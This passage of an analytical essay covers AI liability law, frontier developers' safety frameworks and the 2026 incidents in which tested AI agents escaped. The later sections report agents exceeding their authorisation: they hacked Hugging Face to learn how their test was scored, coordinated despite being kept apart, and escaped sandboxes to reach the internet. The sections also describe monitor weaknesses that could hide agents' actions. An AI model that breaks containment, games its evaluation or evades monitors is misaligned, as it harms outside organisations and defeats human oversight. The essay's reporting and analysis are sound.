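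Critics attacked the moratorium from both sides. Watson came to regret signing the letter, which he thought had frightened the public over nothing. Others thought the scientists had kept too much control. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist, compared them to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade. The meeting concentrated on laboratory safety and largely set aside biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for considering the consequences of their work, but objected that they alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, making public policy in private.

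Watson's complaint relies on hindsight, since nobody in 1974 could have known that the experiments would prove safe. Kennedy's is harder to answer, because it applies even if the scientists got everything right. Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon tried another way of deciding. In 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for the riskier experiments, the city council halted such work and appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to examine it. The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides, then recommended allowing the research with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed.

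## Who would be liable for a harm without precedent?

Unlike the biologists at Asilomar and the councillors in Cambridge, courts mostly act after someone has been hurt. They apply tort law, which lets people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully harmed them. Tort law should also deter carelessness, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. It applies to AI without any new statute. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* calls it "ambient" because it always applies unless a law says otherwise, and no American law exempts software in general.

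Nobody has yet tested liability law on an AI disaster. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the incidents that leading AI companies had recently disclosed as of early November caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Lawyers therefore have to guess how judges would apply rules developed in cases about barges, cricket balls and medicines.

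### What a victim would have to prove

The usual claim would be negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers now. Ramakrishnan also co-wrote RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a guide to how much liability developers might face and how they could reduce it. To win a negligence claim, a victim has to show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that this kind of harm was foreseeable.

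Duty is the easiest part of a negligence claim to establish when somebody is injured or loses property. As Lawfare explains, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are customers. This duty covers accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face incident. The special rules for defective products might not, because the developer hadn't sold anything. But the duty seldom covers purely financial or emotional harm. If a developer's carelessness let its AI sales agent defraud a shopper, Ramakrishnan thinks the shopper would have no negligence claim under current law. An AI that caused a financial crash could presumably leave millions of people without a negligence claim for the same reason.

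Breach is harder to prove, because the victim has to show what a careful developer would have done differently. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes frontier developers' practices as often highly opaque, and many of the outside experts who could explain them to a jury used to work for the companies. Ramakrishnan suggests letting jurors infer carelessness from a model's behaviour itself if the same act would be a serious crime when done by a person. Courts already allow similar inferences, for instance when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by.

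A claimant would also have to prove causation. Suppose terrorists had a 10 per cent chance of carrying out a biological attack without a certain AI model, and its release raised this to 15 per cent. If an attack happens and nobody knows whether they used the model, the chance that it made the difference is only one in three. Courts normally require more than one in two, so the claim would fail, even though the release made an attack 50 per cent more likely. Records of the attackers' conversations with the model could solve this problem.

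The developer could also blame the terrorists. Andrew Ng, who made the Mars comparison, has argued that liability should apply only to particular applications of AI, never to the general models underneath them. Ramakrishnan calls this position indefensible, but he wouldn't hold developers responsible for every crime. For example, he doesn't think a developer should have to pay if someone learns programming from its model and uses that skill to steal.

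### Is "exotic" a defence?

A developer that calls a disaster exotic is in effect arguing that it was unforeseeable, meaning that a reasonable company would not have anticipated it.

Two lawsuits over the same fire ended differently because the evidence differed. In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and sparks from welding set it alight. The owner of a burnt wharf sued and lost, because the trial judge found that the crew could not reasonably have been expected to know that the oil would burn on water. The owners of two damaged ships then sued with different evidence, and the judge in their case found that a fire had been possible but very unlikely. They won on appeal in 1966. The appeal judges held that a reasonable person doesn't ignore even a small risk without a good reason, such as the expense of removing it.

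A risk can also be foreseeable but small enough to accept. In another case from 1951, a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground. Players had hit balls that far only about six times in 30 years, and Britain's highest court decided that the club hadn't been negligent. Lord Reid, one of the judges, added that if people couldn't play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play it there. These rulings don't bind American courts, but American judges also weigh how likely and how serious a harm is.

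A developer therefore has a weak defence if it argues only that the harm was unprecedented or improbable. It has a better one if nobody knew how such harm could happen, as with the burning oil in the first lawsuit. Even then, a victim usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not every step that led to it. An AI-aided cyberattack would easily meet that test. Extinction is more debatable, because the complete chain of events has never happened and experts disagree about whether it could.

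### Do a developer's own warnings count against it?

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 extinction statement, and a victim's lawyer would certainly show it to a jury. But the statement doesn't describe how AI might kill anyone, so it would be weak evidence that a particular accident was foreseeable.

Test results are much better evidence. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Ramakrishnan notes that in June 2026 it reported that one of its models had become able to. After that, OpenAI could hardly call an AI-aided pathogen unforeseeable. A rival that had reported no such results could hardly do so either, because foreseeability depends on what a reasonable developer should have known, and OpenAI's reports were public.

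Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had answered a claim about misaligned behaviour by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did when it was sued over Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after its chatbot allegedly encouraged him. A company that said it had released a dangerous model without any way to reduce the danger would risk punitive damages, an extra sum that courts award to punish malicious or reckless conduct.

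Liability also gives companies a reason not to look for risks. A careful record of tests can help a developer show that it took care, but a plaintiff can also use it to show that the developer knew of the risk. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing for AI because everyone else depends on developers to discover what their systems might do. He suggests that legislatures consider higher damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose the harm they cause.

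### When is a precaution worth its cost?

In 1947 an American judge, Learned Hand, had to decide whether a barge owner had been careless. The barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner was at fault if the burden of a precaution (*B*) was less than the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss (*L*):

*B* < *P* × *L*

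Jurors seldom see the formula. Under California's standard instructions, they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. But the formula shows how an unlikely disaster can still require a large precaution.

Suppose spending $100 million would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $1 billion, ten times the cost of the precaution, so a developer that doesn't take it is negligent. Now suppose the developer is worth $50 billion. It can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $50 million, and it has no financial reason to spend $100 million. Economists call a defendant like this judgment-proof.

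With these figures, the precaution would pay for itself only if the developer were worth over $100 billion. Even that threshold may be too low, because much of an AI company's value comes from profits investors expect in the future, which could disappear along with its reputation after a disaster.

Extinction is the extreme case. American agencies value a life at $10 million. At that figure, 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and even a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of $80 billion. Hand's formula would in principle require enormous precautions, but the developer would expect to pay nothing for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

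People could ask a court to stop the developer beforehand, but calling the risk "exotic" would weaken their case more than it would in a suit brought after the harm. In 2010 an American appeals court rejected a challenge to the Large Hadron Collider, partly because a speculative fear of future harm didn't give anyone standing to sue.

### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is the best-known advocate of tougher rules. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he starts with the example of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand. The neighbour has to pay, however good the cage was, because the law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and can cause serious harm even when people are careful. Weil wants the law to treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

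He argues that some AI failures come from behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. In such a case the developer had no reasonable precaution to take, so the victims would get nothing under negligence law.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model could itself be the careless act. A Pennsylvania court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it knowingly sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan is probably right about the law. But it's harder for a jury to decide whether a model should have been released at all than whether its developer skipped a test, so Weil's worry still matters in practice.

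Strict liability does nothing to raise the limit on what a developer can pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a firm with $5 billion, a possible disaster costing $200 billion, and three safety programmes. His figures imply these costs:

| Safety programme | Price | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Firm's expected cost if always liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
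| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is the best for society, since it costs $190 million more than the basic one but prevents another $1.8 billion of expected harm. A strictly liable firm would still choose the basic programme, because it costs the firm least.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better here because a careful firm can avoid liability altogether. If juries cleared any firm that had adopted the advanced programme, the firm would adopt it, since $50 million with no liability is cheaper than $60 million. But if juries insisted on the comprehensive programme, as Hand's formula implies they should, the firm would have to spend $200 million to be safe from lawsuits, and it would do better to buy the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. So negligence helps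 somewhat, but even in Ramakrishnan's own example it doesn't get the firm to do what it should.

He also objects that a strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its model does but collects only part of the benefit. Such a developer might train a model to refuse questions about safe doses of a common medicine because a few users could misuse the answers. Weil answers that governments should subsidise useful AI directly. That would help keep developers in business, but a general subsidy wouldn't give them a reason to let the model answer those questions.

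Judges may not accept strict liability. They have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and many won't call an activity abnormally dangerous once it is common. Weil would limit it to harm from especially dangerous capabilities. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) also recommends it for only some AI harms, and would consider easing the rules for technologies that have proved safer, perhaps including future self-driving cars. These narrower versions avoid most of the problem with medical advice. But someone would have to decide which capabilities count as dangerous, and that is hard for a skill like finding software flaws, which helps both hackers and the people defending against them.

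### Charging for near misses

Weil's more original idea deals with losses too large for anyone to pay. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes, so that developers pay in advance for losses they couldn't cover afterward. Courts could award these damages even if the developer hadn't been malicious or reckless.

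In the earlier example, the expected loss was $1 billion, but the developer expected to pay only $50 million of it, leaving $950 million uncovered. Suppose the same flaw also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a small accident first. If a court charged an extra $9.5 billion for that accident, the developer's expected cost would rise by the uncovered $950 million. The developer could afford the charge, and the $100 million precaution would now be well worth its cost.

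Weil's proposal is clever, but it has several weaknesses. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the small accident did $10 million of harm, Weil's $9.5 billion in punitive damages would be 950 times the compensation. The court would also need its own estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and as we've seen, experts agree little about that. If the jury put the chance at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages would fall to $95 million.

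It also isn't obvious which accidents should count. OpenAI's Operator agent once spent $31 of a user's money on eggs without permission. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) suggests that the same failure might have allowed much larger losses, but few people would see the egg purchase as a narrow escape from catastrophe.

Weil concedes that companies might prevent the warning accidents without doing much about the larger danger. To discourage this, he would allow the extra damages only where the cheapest ways of preventing further small accidents would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This limit is sensible, though a court might struggle to apply it. His proposal also can't help if the first serious failure is the catastrophe.

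### Insurance and the nuclear example

Weil also wants compulsory insurance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes his current version, in which the required cover grows with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Suppose the developer in the example had to insure against the whole $1 trillion, and treat the 1-in-1,000 risk as annual. A fair premium would be about $1 billion a year without the precaution and almost nothing with it, so the insurer would have a good reason to send inspectors.

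No insurer could pay $1 trillion, and insurers have no record of AI disasters to base premiums on. They also couldn't list all the ways a model that can do almost anything might go wrong.

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a reactor has to buy a set amount of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The industry isn't liable for damage beyond that amount, and Congress decides what to do about it.

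A pool like this would give AI companies a reason to watch one another, because each would pay for the others' mistakes. But five developers worth $50 billion each could cover at most a quarter of a $1 trillion loss. And if their liability were capped, they would again have no financial reason to prevent losses above the cap. Nuclear operators' liability is capped too, but a powerful regulator also inspects them, so liability isn't all that keeps them careful.

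Compulsory insurance could ruin small firms, as could the testing costs that critics call regulatory capture. Requiring it only for models with dangerous capabilities would spare most of them. Open models would be harder to spare, since their developers publish the trained model for anyone to copy and change. As Ramakrishnan points out, users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't monitor the model or take it back. An insurer would charge heavily for that risk. Open models also let independent researchers study how AI works and make it less likely that a few companies will control it, but neither benefit would lower the premium.

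In 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote that America should regulate AI by building on tort law. Two years later, with dangerous capabilities emerging, he thinks liability is not enough and the law must also require developers to investigate and reduce risks beforehand, with independent checks. In an economic model by Chen and colleagues, liability can't fully control extreme risks either, and regulation can do better.

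### Bills to widen or narrow liability

American legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. The most far-reaching limit was Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer wouldn't be liable for "critical harms" from a frontier model if the developer hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by following European Union safety rules or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that OpenAI supported the bill.

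The bill would have removed liability for ordinary carelessness in the cases where Hand's formula requires the most care. This would have made little difference after a $1 trillion loss, since nobody could collect most of it anyway, but it could have mattered a lot to the victims of a $2 billion loss. The text on file with the Illinois General Assembly protects only developers that have trained, or begun training, a model above a very high threshold of computing power or cost, so smaller firms would have stayed fully liable.

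On 22 May the Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee. The state passed a different law that summer, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported, according to the Daily Herald. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. California's SB 53 doesn't let private citizens sue over violations either, so victims would still have to rely on ordinary tort claims.

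Other proposals would make those claims easier:

- California has already passed a law, AB 316, that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.
- The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from 2025, would let people sue developers under rules like those for defective products.
- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would allow claims for negligence and strict liability. As Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) explains, it covers financial and psychological harm too, which would fill the gap that left the defrauded shopper without a claim.

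The Hugging Face incident and others like it brought the subject back to Congress in the autumn. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 September senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI. A week later, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026). None of these federal proposals would enable a developer to pay for a loss larger than its total assets.

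## What have developers promised, and what did they do in 2026?

No company could pay for the worst disasters, so much depends on what developers do to prevent them. Developers make most of their promises in safety frameworks that they write themselves and can change. In 2026, AI agents from several companies got out of tests and into other people's computers, so outsiders could compare the promises with what the companies did.

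### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle behind it as an if-then commitment: if a model has a certain dangerous ability, then the company must have certain safeguards. In outline, it works like this:

1. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons.
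2. It sets a threshold. Anthropic's is a model that could significantly help somebody with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
3. It tests new models to see whether they have reached the threshold.
4. If a model has, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model.

Sceptics can accept such a promise too, since it costs little beyond the testing if no model reaches the threshold.

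The third step has been the hardest. Anthropic's models now pass most of the company's quick biology tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study finishes. Anthropic says that it has added the safeguards anyway in doubtful cases.

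Other companies soon copied the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that by early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on them.

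### What the frameworks cover

The most exotic dangers on these lists are loss of control and AI that automates AI research, which is how an intelligence explosion would begin. The companies treat them quite differently:

| Framework | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Main promise | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Covered, as sabotage by misaligned AI | Covered | Publish risk reports, pursue safety goals, delay in some situations | Chief executive and a safety officer, sometimes with the board and a trust |
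| OpenAI, April 2025 | Mostly left for further research | Covered | Add safeguards before release, or earlier for the most dangerous models | Company leaders, advised by an internal group |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Covered in an exploratory way | Covered | Tighten security and review the case for safety | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta, February 2025 | Not covered | Not covered | Stop development if a risk it does cover is critical | Senior managers |

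Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the most detailed definitions. A model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if progress normally multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9 each year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

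In July, Anthropic clarified that the second test doesn't apply if AI is doing much of the work but overall progress is steady or slowing. The test is meant to detect a runaway process. But a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without crossing this threshold.

Anthropic's other exotic threshold covers misaligned systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. A system reaches it when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks this is most likely to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with its successor's training or with the evidence about its own safety. For such systems, Anthropic promises to report on what its models can do and how it monitors them. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its systems won't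 commit such sabotage. It expects to make that argument for its own systems but doesn't guarantee it.

OpenAI's framework has two levels of danger. OpenAI has to secure a "High" model before releasing it and have safeguards for a "Critical" model during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that OpenAI hadn't yet specified the safeguards for Critical models.

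These levels apply to AI self-improvement, among other abilities. OpenAI treated autonomous replication and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, only as subjects for research, because it thought people didn't yet understand them well enough or know how to test for them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks. OpenAI partly addressed this complaint in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, which includes loss of control among the risks it sorts into tiers.

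OpenAI also said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Google DeepMind has likewise argued that one company's security measures achieve much less if others don't adopt them. Meta's first framework made a firmer promise, but it covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

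None of these companies gives a regulator or an outside expert a veto. The nearest thing is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval when its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' systems are dangerous anyway.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic made a stronger promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that commitment.

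Anthropic's main reason was a version of the replacement argument. It said that if it stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also said that ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the safeguards it might need later were beyond any single company. RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible, and would probably require help from national security agencies.

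Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged candour. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold means an expensive pause, a company has a motive to find that it hasn't.

The old pledge always had exceptions. The first version allowed one in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the rewrite, which he led, but concedes that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to the pledge whatever happened.

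Under the new policy, Anthropic commits itself to delay in two situations, and only for models past the automated research threshold:

- It has a clear lead. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- All the competitors with such models have strong safety measures. It will then delay until its own are at least as good.

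This leaves out the situation people most fear, a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

In exchange, Anthropic offers more information. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which covers some models that only its own staff use and has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. At least 200 employees see the full text. Anthropic must get an outside review if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, about three months early.

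Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to think it better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise that the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". They also point out that a report calling the risk unacceptable won't alarm governments as much as a pause would. If no company can stop alone, they say, Anthropic should be pushing harder for laws that would stop everybody.

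That last criticism seems right, and Anthropic later partly addressed it. The point about candour is a good argument for changing how thresholds work, but it does little to justify dropping the pledge. A promise to pause is useful partly because breaking it is embarrassing. Anthropic dropped the promise before keeping it became a burden, and so avoided both the burden and most of the embarrassment.

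### The agents get out

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

In its own review, published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

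On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Google and Meta have also reported that models under test did things their developers hadn't planned or had forbidden, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. Across OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, some models reached the internet and intruded on websites, so far without significant consequences.

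OpenAI found more cases as it looked through its records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026), a sceptical French account, mentions access to four Australian government systems and the publication of 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users.

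The July breach also raised the question of whether OpenAI had broken its own rules. Safety experts in Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, suggested that the agents might already qualify as Critical, a category so dangerous that OpenAI's framework called for a temporary halt. OpenAI hadn't classified any model as Critical at that point. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model not yet released. It confirmed the classification on 1 September and began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later, with restrictions on hacking.

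Astra crossed OpenAI's highest threshold, Critical, and reached customers in the same week. This doesn't necessarily violate OpenAI's framework, which allows a Critical model if its safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI itself decided whether the safeguards were good enough, and it also wanted to sell the model.

### Who stopped, and for how long?

Both OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work:

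| 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models before release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
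| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | No end date announced |
| November | Anthropic | Early training of its next model | Six weeks, possibly longer |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's August slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. The company also began rewriting its framework. The extra monitoring added about 20 per cent to its computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). That is a substantial increase for a company short of computing power, and it suggests that OpenAI did more than issue statements.

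The August changes didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. It then set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found unknown flaws in software OpenAI used, escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Training resumed on 1 October.

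The word "trivially" does not rule out routes that take some effort. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year in which they had found several further weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected the safeguards on its working systems, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

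In November OpenAI published stricter rules for each stage of a model's development. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training takes place without an internet connection, work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds. These are useful precautions against the kind of escape that has already happened. But staff can only use the cutoff if they know there is a problem, and in July it took OpenAI a week after the attack ended to work out that its agents were involved.

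Developers can also keep selling models while training is paused. Le Recul points out that OpenAI released a new model, also classed as Critical, four days after announcing the September pause. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. That decision is probably the best example of a developer giving up something valuable because of a warning sign.

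Anthropic's November delay is more unusual. Amodei said no security or safety problem had prompted it, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company wanted time to move staff to safety work and to protect its models better against theft. If that account is accurate, Anthropic delayed without a specific warning sign, and critics have usually found such delays much harder to get from developers than testing or disclosure.

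The pause came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, and Amodei called the delays costly. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the share price jumped on the news. That jump counts against the claim that investors will always punish caution, though one day's trading can't show that caution is profitable.

### How fast should the frontier move?

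On 12 September, Amodei had called for a slowdown in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title resembles that of an employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: companies should let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, democratic governments and the industry should jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States should seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did.

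Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and mentioned that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay shows that a company can be careful without a collective agreement, but not that it can do so without losing to less careful competitors.

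Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improving AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. Agencies or licensed third parties could block a model's training or release. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. In the meantime, Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait.

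He still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might develop it first and because he believes people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise would mean more if he described what evidence would convince the company.

Amodei also thinks a careful company can improve its rivals through what he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz criticizes this approach in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are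 "woefully inadequate", so getting other companies to race towards them doesn't justify encouraging everyone to race towards superintelligence as well.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how far superintelligence should exceed people. They think even an AI with perfectly human values could escape control if nobody could understand what it was doing. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

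OpenAI suggests measuring a model's capability with other tests and perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts the next word of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from reasoning step by step. The proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Under OpenAI's plan the companies would agree on the limits, while Amodei wants the law to set them. Amodei's version seems more credible after a year in which companies judged their own thresholds.

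### Prediction come true, or a badly run test?

People who fear a loss of control see the July breach as the failure they predicted. The agents sought access that was useful for their task, as instrumental convergence predicts, and hundreds of them cooperated to get it even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. AIs at other companies have behaved similarly, which makes it harder to blame the breach on something peculiar to one company's training. Sceptics had asked to see an AI do something dangerous before they would take the theory seriously, and the breach is an example.

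A sceptic can answer that OpenAI asked agents to hack, put them in an environment with a security flaw, and found that they hacked. On this view, the lesson is to configure the test properly, limit what software can reach, and watch the logs, as security engineers have taught for decades. The incidents also fell far short of extinction. Nobody died, and the companies stopped the activity and repaired many of the faults.

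The sceptic is right about the scale. These incidents provide no evidence that the agents had lasting aims of their own or would have resisted being shut down. They also don't show how often agents misbehave. A hundred affected organisations could mean that agents misbehave routinely, or that they misbehaved in a tiny fraction of a very large number of runs, and the first would be more alarming.

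But a configuration error explains only how an agent got out, not why it did. In Anthropic's cases the reason may be innocent, since a model in a badly configured test could mistake a real company for part of the exercise. That is harder to believe of agents that attacked an outside company to learn about the scoring of their own test.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, partly in response to this kind of problem. Under the new version, models should understand what people intend instead of following instructions literally, and OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully do so, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. This suggests that the breaches weren't purely a matter of bad configuration, which tighter security alone could have fixed.

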